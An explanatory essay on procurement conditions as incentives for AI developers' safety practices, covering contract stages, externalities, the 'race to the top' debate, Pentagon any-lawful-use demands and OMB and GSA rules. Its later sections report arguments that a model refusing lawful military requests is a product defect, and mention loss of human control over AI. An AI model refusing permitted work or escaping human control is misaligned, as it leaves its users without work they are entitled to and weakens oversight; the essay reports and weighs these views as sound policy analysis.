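# Procurement requirements as commercial incentives for AI safety

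## What a purchasing requirement is and which kinds of safety it can ask for

Procurement is the buying of goods and services from outside suppliers. Large buyers usually set conditions for their suppliers. A procurement requirement is any condition a supplier must meet to win a contract, keep it or be paid under it. Governments have long used these requirements to pursue goals beyond the purchase itself, such as directing business to minority-owned firms or reducing environmental damage.

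Most public bodies now buy their AI rather than build it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) cites US Senator Gary Peters's 2023 statement that over half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors, and reports that five of the seven cities studied could not develop AI themselves. The US government also buys more goods and services than any other entity in the world, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). Public buyers might therefore be able to make AI developers more careful by refusing to buy carelessly developed systems.

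### Why a developer might need a push

AI companies compete to release better models sooner, and a week of safety testing can delay a release by a week. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described how such pressure affects hazardous industries. Managers push for lower costs, workers look for ways to save effort, and everyday practice drifts toward the edge of safe operation without anyone choosing to be unsafe. He traced disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to this drift. He argued that safety campaigns can counter it, but only for as long as someone sustains them.

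Rasmussen drew on ships and industrial plants, so applying the mechanism to AI companies is an analogy. The analogy seems fair because the mechanism depends on competitive pressure and a safety margin that can shrink without immediate visible effect, and AI development plausibly has both.

Customers could push AI companies toward safety through revenue rather than campaigning. If a company loses a sale because it has not done a security test, its sales staff have a reason to want the test, and commercial pressure favors testing instead of working against it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes a similar argument. It counts procurement among four market mechanisms that could reward lower AI risk, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' checks. It cites the US military's influence over its suppliers and the codes that Walmart and Apple impose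 on theirs. These precedents come from other industries, and the paper does not claim that market forces are enough to protect the public.

### Where a safety condition can enter a purchase

Suppose a state benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions. It first writes a specification, which describes what it needs, and publishes it in a solicitation, the public call for offers. (Federal agencies post solicitations online for most contracts above $25,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023).) The specification can require safety as a property of the product, such as a maximum error rate on a set of benefits questions or a handover to a human when a resident mentions an emergency. Vendors base their prices on the requirements in the solicitation, so adding a forgotten one later will probably cost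 extra.

The next kind of requirement concerns eligibility, or who may win a contract at all. Before awarding a contract, a federal agency has to find the company "responsible", meaning that it meets general standards for a dependable contractor. Officials can also exclude a firm from federal contracts for a period. A buyer could similarly make a safety practice a condition of entry, for instance by accepting offers only from developers that test each model before release. Such a pass-or-fail condition is strong because a developer can't make up for failing it by offering a low price.

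Scoring lets a vendor make up for weak safety with strengths elsewhere. In one evaluation that a purchasing specialist showed Johnson and colleagues, ten city employees rated each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. A city can add safety to such a list, but the effect depends on its weight. If safety carries 5 points in 100 and price carries 40, a careless vendor with a cheap product can still win. Some cities also ask vendors questions from a fact sheet by the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, about the data behind a system, the conditions under which the vendor tested it, and the results.

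The contract then turns promises into enforceable duties. The cities' own templates require minimum data security and can give the city ownership of data that the vendor collects. Negotiators also argue over indemnification, meaning who pays if, for example, a resident sues over bias. A GovAI addendum adds a plan for responding to AI incidents and a means for the city to audit performance. Omissions matter just as much. One city struggled to reach its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

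*How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analyzed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. Cybersecurity accounted for 3.0%, transparency for 5.3%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%. These are shares of provisions, not of contracts, and one well-drafted security clause can have a large effect even in a long contract. Still, the figures suggest that safety is a minor subject in these states' AI contracts.

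After signing a contract, the buyer checks the delivered product before paying for it, a step called acceptance. AI complicates this step. The cities had to sign before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and when harms appeared in use, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. The benefits agency could protect itself by making payment depend on a trial with its own residents' questions.

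After acceptance, officials monitor cost, quality and timeliness for the life of the contract, as they would for any purchase. Chatbots are unusual because the vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year, so passing the acceptance test is weak evidence about the system six months later. Useful monitoring conditions include notice of model changes, prompt reports of incidents and a right to repeat the acceptance test.

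The last step is termination. A standard federal clause lets the contracting officer, the official with authority over the contract, end it by written notice whenever that is "in the Government's interest", without proving a breach. This power is much of the reason vendors comply with the earlier conditions. The threat of termination is weaker if the agency has rebuilt its work around the product and cannot easily stop using it.

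Many AI purchases skip most of these steps. City employees can often buy cheap tools with a government payment card, or use free ones such as ChatGPT, and the city then accepts the vendor's terms unchanged. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that another government has negotiated, often without renegotiating the terms. Card purchases and free tools are more troubling for AI safety because they include the general-purpose products of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and because the buyer asks the least of the vendor in these cases.

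### Who writes the terms

US federal purchasing rules come in layers. Congress passes the statutes. Below them is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for executive agencies. The Secretary of Defense and the heads of NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA) issue it jointly, according to Washington Headquarters Services' *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*. Agencies add their own supplements, and the defense supplement is itself substantial. GSA runs shared contracts that other agencies order from, so a single GSA clause can reach many buyers. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also issues memoranda, some on AI, that instruct agencies how to buy.

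The FAR governs the agencies, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and the contract binds the vendor. A federal safety rule therefore binds an AI developer only when its terms enter a contract, though courts sometimes treat a clause the FAR requires as part of the contract even if an official left it out.

The FAR also has gaps in coverage. It requires main contractors to pass certain terms down to their suppliers (flowdown), but not every term flows down, and the government cannot directly enforce those that do against the supplier. This matters whenever an agency buys one firm's software with another firm's AI inside it. Agreements called "other transactions", which some agencies use for research and prototypes, fall outside the FAR.

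OMB (2026) describes a rewrite of the entire FAR that aims for faster delivery, stronger competition and better value, so buyers who might resist pressure for speed are under some of that pressure themselves. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that virtually all agencies already work under temporary versions of the new text, and that the September 2026 proposals give no date for final rules. One of those proposals covers commercial products, which presumably include most off-the-shelf AI. Under it, an agency would generally need a formal exception to add a clause that the FAR does not prescribe for commercial purchases, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). If the final rule keeps this restriction, individual agencies will find it harder to add their own safety clauses, and more will depend on the central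 rule-writers.

A private company has no FAR, but its staff do much the same job. The purchasing team compares suppliers and negotiates price, the security team checks how suppliers handle data, and the lawyers negotiate liability. Their influence depends largely on whether any of them can stop a purchase. In the city interviews, some cities required technology staff to review a purchase before it could go ahead, while others treated that review as optional advice.

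### Safety for the customer and safety for everyone else

"Safety" can mean two different things in a purchasing requirement. The first is product safety, which means the reliability, security and data protection that benefit the customer itself. If the benefits chatbot leaks residents' records, the agency faces the lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has an obvious reason to demand good data protection.

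Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, such as help for weapons-makers, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. Catastrophic-risk practices are what a developer does to lower that risk, such as testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon before releasing it. The benefits agency gains nothing particular from that test, because its chatbot answers questions about housing support equally well with or without it.

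Economists call the effect of that test an externality: a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the sale and so does not enter the price. A formula that Moreira Tomei and colleagues use for AI investments makes the problem easy to see:

$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda \cdot \sigma(X)$$

Here $RAV$ is the investment's risk-adjusted value to the investor, $E(X)$ is the expected return, $\sigma(X)$ is the return's standard deviation, and $\lambda$ is how much the investor dislikes variation in the return. In an invented example, a tool has an expected value of $1 million to a buyer, with a standard deviation of $400,000, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the tool is worth $800,000. If the vendor improves reliability enough to halve the standard deviation, the value rises to $900,000, and the buyer should be willing to pay up to $100,000 for the improvement.

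If the vendor runs the weapons test instead, and the test spares the public an expected $50 million of harm, the formula still gives it a value of zero, because neither $E(X)$ nor $\sigma(X)$ changes for this buyer. The authors acknowledge that $E(X)$ is a private return, which excludes externalities unless someone deliberately adds them. They also suggest that $\lambda$ falls during periods of AI hype. At $\lambda = 0.1$, even the reliability improvement would be worth only $20,000, so a buyer caught up in the hype may underpay for product safety as well.

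Governments are a partial exception, since they can choose to count harm to outsiders. The FAR's guiding principles include "fulfilling public policy objectives" alongside cost, quality and timeliness, which leaves room for a condition that does nothing for the purchasing agency. Officials may not set such conditions, though. In the city interviews, cost was central to what employees chose to buy.

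Purchasing requirements can also be divided into rules on how the buyer uses AI and rules on how the seller builds it. If the benefits agency must have a human review every refusal of benefits that involves AI, the rule may protect residents very well, but the developer can sell the same model as before. A rule that the developer test the model before release changes what the developer does. Some of the cities adopted rules of use for their own high-risk systems, in the form of internal usage protocols and regular monitoring. The GovAI addendum puts duties on vendors, although an incident plan or an audit right does not directly govern how a model is trained. Rules of use can affect sellers indirectly, when a buyer needs documents from the developer to comply, but a long list of such rules is poor evidence that anyone is paying developers to be safer.

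### Three tests

Three things determine whether a procurement requirement makes safety worth money to a developer: which kind of safety it requires, if any; whether the buyer can check compliance; and whether enough money is at stake to change the developer's decisions.

A condition has to pass all three. Roughly, a seller that cares only about money will adopt a practice when

$$p \cdot R > C$$

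where $R$ is what the seller loses if the buyer withholds its business, $p$ is the chance that the buyer notices the practice is missing, and $C$ is the cost of the practice, including any delay. Real developers have other motives (reputation, law, their own fear of accidents), so this isolates the part of the incentive that comes from the contract.

The Federation of American Scientists gives a median value of about $1 million for a set of more than 600 state AI contracts from 2023. If the buyer has a one-in-five chance of catching a missing practice, a contract of that size justifies spending at most $200,000 on safety work, even if all the revenue is profit. That might cover a decent security review, but it would not come close to paying a frontier developer to hold back a new model for a month. Many buyers asking for the same practice would raise $R$, but if each asked for something different,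 the seller would mostly have more paperwork.

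## Three views of what buyers can do for AI safety

People disagree about whether purchasing conditions can make AI developers safer, partly because they have different kinds of safety in mind. Some researchers and developers hold that customers will pay for safety and that competition will then spread it. Critics reply that customers pay for products that work, and that people outside the sale need law or liability to protect them. The US Department of Defense holds that an elected government should be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a seller who adds its own limits makes the product less dependable.

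### Buyers can make safety pay

*Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes* (McCrudden, 2004) calls the use of government contracts for social ends "linkage" and says it was popular in nineteenth-century Europe and North America, particularly to address labor standards and unemployment. Economists had objected that linkage is inefficient, and lawyers that it conflicts with free competition and international trade law. In *Buying Social Justice* (2007), which covers countries including Britain, the United States and South Africa, McCrudden argues that governments can legitimately and efficiently use contracts to reduce discrimination.

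*Linking International Markets and Global Justice*, a book review, asks whether a state may do as a customer what it could not lawfully do as a regulator. A similar question arises for AI, because a government with no legal power to order safety tests could still decline to buy from developers that skip them. Supporters see this as an opportunity, while critics see it as a way to bypass the legislature.

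Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* calls AI procurement a regulatory tool that researchers and policymakers have overlooked. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that purchasing requirements can influence the design of a military system from the start, whereas a weapons review assesses whether armed forces may lawfully use it.

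These texts explain why a government might want to use its purchases this way. Moreira Tomei and colleagues explain why sellers might go along. Their argument runs roughly like this:

- Large companies hesitate to adopt AI because they can't measure or manage its risks. Some suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promising to cover a customer's losses without any cap, just to keep up sales.
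- A supplier that can show lower risk therefore has an advantage. It attracts investment, gets better terms and wins more contracts.
- Competitors notice and reduce their own risks.
- Safer practice therefore spreads through the industry, even where no regulator has ordered it.

The argument depends on buyers being able to tell a careful supplier from a careless one, so the paper puts great weight on disclosure. It models the effect of missing information on a buyer's dislike of risk, $\lambda$:

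$$\lambda(I) = \lambda_0 \cdot e^{s \cdot I}$$

Here $I$ is how much less the buyer knows than the seller, $\lambda_0$ is the buyer's dislike of risk when it knows as much as the seller does, and $s$ determines whether ignorance makes the buyer more or less cautious. Take the invented tool from the previous section, with an expected value of $1 million, a standard deviation of $400,000 and a $\lambda_0$ of 0.5. A fully informed buyer values it at $800,000. If $I$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ rises to about 0.82 and the buyer will pay only about $670,000, so the seller can gain up to $130,000 by disclosing what it knows. But if $s$ is −0.5, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.30 and the uninformed buyer will pay about $879,000, so disclosure would cost the seller about $79,000.

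Moreira Tomei and colleagues allow for both anxious and enthusiastic buyers, but their argument for markets is much stronger when buyers are anxious about what they don't know. When buyers are enthusiastic, a seller does better by withholding information, so somebody has to require its disclosure.

The paper suggests that developers report each quarter how much computing power they use for safety work and for training, and that they publish the scale and results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A buyer who demanded these disclosures would be asking about the developer's conduct as well as its product, and that conduct includes the practices that bear on catastrophic risk.

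For procurement, the authors borrow a model from medical device regulation. A US company can get a new medical device to market faster by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Similarly, an AI developer that met a set of risk benchmarks could get easier access to government contracts, which would give it a commercial reason to meet the benchmarks early. The authors cite research suggesting that a 200% rise in compliance costs could turn a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss, so they want requirements to vary with company size.

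Their case studies are weaker than the argument. After criticism of its encryption, the video-call company Zoom hired outside security firms and then strengthened the encryption, but the people at risk were Zoom's own customers. NASA's strict standards for the Apollo program protected NASA's own astronauts and missions. (The paper also explains those standards through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which dates from the 1980s, after Apollo had ended.) In both cases the buyers themselves were at risk, so neither shows a buyer paying to protect strangers.

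The paper also uses "risk" to mean uncertainty, which need not be harmful. A developer can make its products much more predictable for customers without doing anything about weapons or loss of control.

Anthropic, the frontier developer of the Claude models, makes a related argument that it calls a "race to the top". *Don't rely on a race to the top* summarizes it this way: a company shows that it can lead the industry while prioritizing safety, which makes safety a selling point and puts pressure on other developers to match it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells AI models. The argument doesn't assume that markets reward safety by default. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei had grown concerned before founding the company that market incentives could undermine safety. The strategy tries to reverse those incentives by example.

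His sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei makes the claim about customers more directly. She told a student audience that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" because most businesses do not want unsafe models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* compares the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to published crash tests, which give buyers confidence and set an informal minimum standard for other firms.

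The comparison with cars works best for weaknesses that, like a car's, could hurt the buyer. Amodei acknowledged to the students that the pace of deployment creates a new kind of tension as models grow more capable, and said that Anthropic had delayed its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns. Customers who wanted that model had to wait, and much of the benefit of the delay went to other people.

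### Customers pay for dependable products, and outsiders need law

The critics agree that the mechanism Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe works for product safety. *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that customers get upset when models are unreliable and that developers then hurry to fix them, with one chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday. Once one company has found a fix, its rivals have to find one too.

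Their first objection is that the mechanism does nothing about externalities. Even customers who would gain a little from a practice that reduces catastrophic risk have a reason not to pay for it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million and reduces risk for each of its 10,000 business customers by an amount worth $10,000. Together the customers gain $100 million, so the safeguard is worth having. But no single customer would pay more than $10,000 for it, and each is protected whether it pays or not, so a purchasing manager would have trouble justifying even that amount. A competitor without the safeguard can also charge less or release sooner.

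The essay emphasizes what it calls the adoption problem. Competition may push many developers toward safer practices, but some dangers can be prevented only if every relevant developer adopts them. Anthropic cites its safety framework, a published set of commitments on testing and safeguards, as evidence that others follow its lead, but Meta did not publish one until 17 months after Anthropic. If six developers can each build a dangerous model, and customer pressure gives each a 90% chance of adopting adequate safeguards, the chance that all six adopt them is about 53% ($0.9^6$), assuming the decisions are independent. The essay therefore argues that a race to the top needs to be backed by legal minimum standards, and notes that Anthropic does not appear to have claimed otherwise.

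Dubach's *Two Anthropics* identifies a difficulty in the strategy. A company that wants to influence its rivals has to stay competitive in building the technology it calls dangerous. The faster it builds, the more its contribution to safety depends on rivals copying its practices rather than on its own restraint. Dubach also reports that Dario Amodei told *Fortune* that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure.

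The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, blames the developers for the lack of minimum safety requirements in law. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports his view that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law that applied to every developer would remove the main commercial argument against a costly safeguard, because no competitor could gain by skipping it.

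Liability would instead make developers pay for the harm they cause to outsiders, so they would have a financial reason to reduce the expected harm and could decide how best to do so. But a company can't pay damages larger than its assets, and a catastrophe might cause losses many times larger. Liability alone therefore gives too weak an incentive against the worst outcomes. Required insurance or rules that apply before release could help.

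The two sides are closer here than they first appear. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also favor insurance, suggest that investors could take on extreme AI losses through catastrophe bonds, and say that policymakers may have to help build these markets. The two sides still disagree about how much buyers will do before any law requires it.

### Contracts as a place to make policy

Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, would object to governing AI through contracts even if buyers paid generously for safety. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) describes the US approach to military AI as "regulation by contract", in which agreements between the government and individual vendors increasingly determine how the military may use AI, including for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

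Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, so a limit that one developer negotiates doesn't apply to its competitors. It doesn't necessarily apply to the same developer's model when the government gets it inside another company's software, because the relevant terms may then be in a commercial agreement between the two companies. Some military AI deals also appear to be "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the federal purchasing rules and have no default clauses or dispute procedures. Outsiders who don't know which arrangement applies can't tell whether a promised limit is enforceable.

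The government is also an unusual customer. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that thinks an agency has broken a term generally has to keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money. By then the agency has done whatever the vendor objected to. The vendor may also have a right to terminate, but only after the fact and by withdrawing the whole product. Tillipman thinks technical controls operated by the vendor could do more than contract terms, because they can block a use as it happens. These controls are also vulnerable if the buyer insists on the right to every lawful use.

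Her democratic objection is that the two parties to a contract can change it themselves in days, while a statute goes through public debate and stays in force until legislators change it. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, added language on domestic surveillance to its agreement with the Pentagon, its chief executive announced the change in a social media post after a public backlash. Even someone who approves of the new wording has reason to worry about that process, since the next change might be one they oppose.

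*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) had reached a similar conclusion about civilian agencies. Its central example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. During a constitutional challenge, the courts could not determine how the software took account of gender, and the evidence suggests that the state had left that choice to the vendor. The paper also cites a study of 42 agencies in 23 states in which only one jurisdiction could supply both its algorithm and details of how it was developed.

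Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies buy machine learning with a "procurement mindset", as if it were ordinary equipment, even though its design contains public policy decisions. Purchasing law focuses on price and fair competition among bidders. It generally lets only losing bidders challenge an award, so defendants scored by the software have no say. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat these purchases as policymaking, with outside expertise, public participation and written reasons.

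This is a warning to anyone who hopes procurement will make AI safer, but it doesn't rule the idea out. A legislature could debate a safety standard in public and then use contracts to apply it. McCrudden's defense of linkage fits that arrangement well, and Tillipman criticizes only contracts that stand in for public law. Daniel Castro, in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), takes much the same position as Tillipman on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that neither executive branch pressure nor private contract terms should settle such questions.

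### The buyer is entitled to a tool without the seller's limits

Many AI companies publish an acceptable-use policy, which lists the uses they forbid. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed his department to include an any-lawful-use term in its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Such a term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the company's policy says. He also told the department to use models free of policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this second instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

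The case for this view begins with democratic authority. Voters choose the government, the legislature decides what the armed forces may do, and the courts settle disputes about the law. A company that forbids a lawful use adds a rule that no voter or legislator approved. According to Castro's article in Tech Policy Press, Hegseth has argued that the government, not the vendor, is responsible for deciding what counts as lawful military use.

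The argument applies under any administration. A contributor to Lawfare suggests that a future president should be able to drop xAI, the developer of the Grok models, if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. The writer also notes that reasonable people can disagree with Anthropic's limits. For instance, autonomous weapons might reduce both military and civilian casualties, and intelligence agencies might need AI to analyze public information for threats. If reasonable people disagree about the limits, it is hard to explain why a company's executives should have the final word.

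The Pentagon has a separate argument against a seller's limits, based on reliability. Military planners need to know that a tool will work when they need it. To a commander, a model that refuses a request during an operation has failed just as if the server had crashed. The seller might also change its policy or interpret it more strictly next year, and the buyer can't plan for that. On this reasoning, the limits are a product defect, which the buyer may count against the seller when comparing suppliers.

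A federal appeals court accepted a version of this reasoning in September 2026, when a divided panel upheld the government's treatment of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The court held that a supplier's restrictions can amount to such a risk without any hostile intent, as National Law Review explains, because the statute is concerned with whether the supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers operationally necessary. (Anthropic won a separate case in California under a different statute.)

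Mulligan and Bamberger give this position some support. They objected that a vendor's choices had become part of public decisions without the government examining them, in the case of COMPAS, and the Pentagon makes a similar complaint about acceptable-use policies. But Mulligan and Bamberger want more deliberation before an agency uses a system, while Hegseth's strategy, as Tillipman describes it, treats governance requirements as obstacles to rapid deployment.

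The reliability argument is strongest against unexpected limits, because a buyer can plan around a limit that the seller states clearly before the sale, or use another product for that task. The democratic argument supports the government's freedom to buy elsewhere better than it supports forcing a company to sell on the government's terms. Castro says the disagreement resembles an ordinary procurement dispute, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. He thinks it went beyond that when officials reportedly threatened to invoke emergency production powers or to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

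Tillipman also argues that under an any-lawful-use term, the government is the first and often the only party to interpret what is lawful at the moment of use. That matters most where AI makes possible something legislators never considered, since the law may permit it only because nobody thought to forbid it.

A buyer could accept all of the Pentagon's reasoning and still support many catastrophic-risk practices. Protecting a model from theft or testing it for dangerous capabilities before release doesn't stop the military from using it. The conflict is mainly over refusals and speed. Hegseth's memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. A buyer who believes this will be reluctant to wait for safety work, even work that places no limit on how the buyer uses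 the product.

### Where the views part

Evidence can't settle who ought to decide how an army uses AI, but much of the remaining disagreement is factual, and evidence could change people's views on it.

The three views differ partly on what buyers ask for, which is visible in solicitations, contracts and supplier questionnaires. If Moreira Tomei and colleagues are right that buyers can reward lower risk generally, some of these documents should include questions about dangerous-capability tests or the security of the developer's models, and the answers should affect who wins the contract. If buyers care only about dependable products, the documents should mostly cover accuracy, uptime and data protection. Clauses that forbid the seller to restrict lawful uses would show that buyers want the same freedom of use as the Pentagon.

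The largest buyers may also push in the opposite direction from the rest. The previous section's condition for a safety practice to pay, $p \cdot R > C$, assumed that buyers withhold business only when the practice is missing. Some may withhold it because the practice is present:

$$p \cdot R_{+} - R_{-} > C$$

$R_{+}$ is the business at risk from buyers who want the practice, $p$ is their chance of noticing that it is missing, and $R_{-}$ is the business the seller loses from buyers who object to the practice. Suppose that buyers worth $100 million want a safeguard and have an even chance of noticing its absence, while a government customer worth $30 million refuses to buy a product that has it. The government customer's refusal reduces the seller's commercial incentive to adopt the safeguard from $50 million to $20 million. It would be good evidence for the market argument if a large customer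 paid extra for a developer's restraint. If a large customer instead dropped a developer over its limits, that would show that buyer power is real and can work against safety practices. It would not show that the limits made the product unreliable, which would require cases where a seller's restriction interrupted lawful work and the buyer could not reasonably have planned around it.

The incentive also depends on whether buyers can check what sellers tell them. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) describe an exercise in which a Harvard lab looked for ways to satisfy a procurement checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks involved reading a requirement narrowly, and they argue that buyers without AI expertise may accept a plausible answer in place of a satisfactory one. *Governance as a “Blocker”* adds that the US government's purchasing workforce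 is shrinking while the Pentagon's strategy demands more judgment from it. Cases in which a buyer or an independent auditor caught a false safety claim and the seller lost business as a result would strengthen the market argument. If sellers routinely win contracts on claims that nobody tests, then $p$ is close to zero and even a very large contract gives little incentive.

The sums also have to be large enough to change how a developer builds its models. Comparing a contract's value with the developer's total revenue gives a rough idea of whether they are, though a small contract can have more influence than its value suggests if other customers copy its terms. A better sign would be that the developer changed a release date or a safeguard for all its customers because one group of buyers insisted. If it only made a special version for those buyers, the safety benefit would probably be limited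 to them.

Whether pressure from buyers changes how developers handle catastrophic risks is the hardest thing to establish. The market argument would gain strong support if developers adopted a practice for reducing those risks after customers demanded it and before any law required it, and rivals then followed to avoid losing sales. Timing alone would be weak evidence. Dubach notes that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but that the companies may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. Purchasing records or internal documents showing that a company adopted a practice because of lost sales would be much better evidence. The case for law would be stronger if developers kept improving the features customers notice while cutting or delaying work that protects third parties, and lost no business as a result.

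## What US civilian agencies require when they buy AI

The US government publishes the rules its civilian agencies follow when they buy AI, so anyone can check which kinds of safety those agencies ask for. OMB has issued instructions on these purchases since 2024, and GSA has written a contract clause for chatbots and similar products. Most of these rules protect the agency's data, its freedom to change suppliers, and the people its decisions affect. Very little in them concerns catastrophic risk. The clearest exception was a recommendation about testing, which OMB dropped after about six months.

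### The 2024 rules

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), a memo better known as M-24-18, set out OMB's first detailed rules for buying AI. Like other federal purchasing rules, it applied to vendors only through their contracts. It did not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies, or ordinary commercial software with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

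Its strictest rules covered "rights-impacting" AI, such as a system that ranks applications for disability benefits, and "safety-impacting" AI, such as one that controls a dam's floodgates. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring existing contracts for such systems into line. They had to stop using any system whose risks they could not manage, unless they obtained a waiver. For the vendor of the benefits system, compliance could mean:

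- giving the agency accuracy figures for different demographic groups and information about the training data;
- letting the agency test the system in realistic conditions, preferably on data the vendor had never seen, so that the vendor could not tune the system to pass;
- reporting serious malfunctions, such as one that costs a life or disrupts critical infrastructure, normally within 72 hours;
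- supplying what the agency needs to explain an adverse decision and hear an appeal.

M-24-18 added requirements for general-purpose generative AI, meaning tools such as chatbots that an agency buys for many staff and purposes. Contracts had to require vendors to document their testing before release, their red-teaming (adversarial testing), and their fixes for any problems found. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for test results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. Agencies could accept documents from the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, as part of the evidence.

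That recommendation came closer to catastrophic-risk practices than anything in the later rules, but it was weak. OMB set no standard that a model had to pass, so a developer could comply by handing over poor results. Still, a developer that had never run such tests would have had to admit it to a customer, and a competitor might have had results to show. OMB counted on this rivalry, arguing in the memo that competition can help "as vendors compete to reduce risks to security and safety". Moreira Tomei and colleagues make essentially the same argument about markets.

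The rules for ordinary AI contracts applied only to solicitations issued from late March 2025, and OMB published replacements on April 3, which left almost no time to see whether the original rules would work.

### The 2025 replacements

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. M-25-21 merges the two older categories into "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep humans in charge of it and give people a way to appeal. These rules mostly govern use, and under them vendors only have to provide documents and cooperate with tests.

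M-25-22 affects contracts more directly, and applies to solicitations issued from about the start of October 2025 and to older contracts that agencies renew after that. It calls for contract terms on regular testing and monitoring, and for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercially available models without its explicit consent, so a company that normally trains on customers' conversations has to exclude the agency's unless it consents.

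The memo also tries to prevent lock-in, where leaving a supplier is very expensive for the customer. Vendors are to make data and models portable, share the knowledge a successor would need, and be open about prices. These measures make an agency's threat to terminate a contract more credible, though they are not safety requirements. M-25-22 also tells agencies to favor AI developed and produced in the United States.

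M-25-22 has no separate rules for generative AI, so it drops the earlier list of red-team subjects. An agency can still ask a vendor whether it tested its model for biological weapons risks, but the agency has to think of the question itself and persuade the vendor to answer.

### Truthfulness and political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "woke AI" in the federal government. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that in August, Josh Gruenbaum, an official at the General Services Administration (GSA), announced the addition of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the agency's largest shared contract, the Multiple Award Schedule. In announcing it, he said that AI bought by the government "must prioritize truth and accuracy over ideological agendas".

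OMB turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025 with M-26-04. Agencies that buy large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, must write two principles into their contracts. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be nonpartisan and not slant its answers toward a political doctrine. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures.

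A vendor has to provide at least its acceptable-use policy, a model or system card (a document describing how a model was built and how it performs), guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, such as information about training and tests for bias.

M-26-04 concerns how the model itself behaves, so it could lead a developer to change its product. The truthfulness part is ordinary product safety. The neutrality part is harder to comply with, because a vendor can't easily predict which answers an official will consider partisan. The document requirement might also give agencies some safety information, because frontier developers often report dangerous-capability tests in their system cards. But the memo requires only the card, so a developer that ran no such tests could probably still comply.

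### GSA's first draft

Each agency had to turn the instructions in OMB's memoranda into contract terms. GSA tried to write one standard clause, 552.239-7001, to do this for everything bought through its contracts. It circulated a version in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), and released another on March 6.

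The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) points out that the draft appeared soon after the Pentagon demanded similar freedom from Anthropic.

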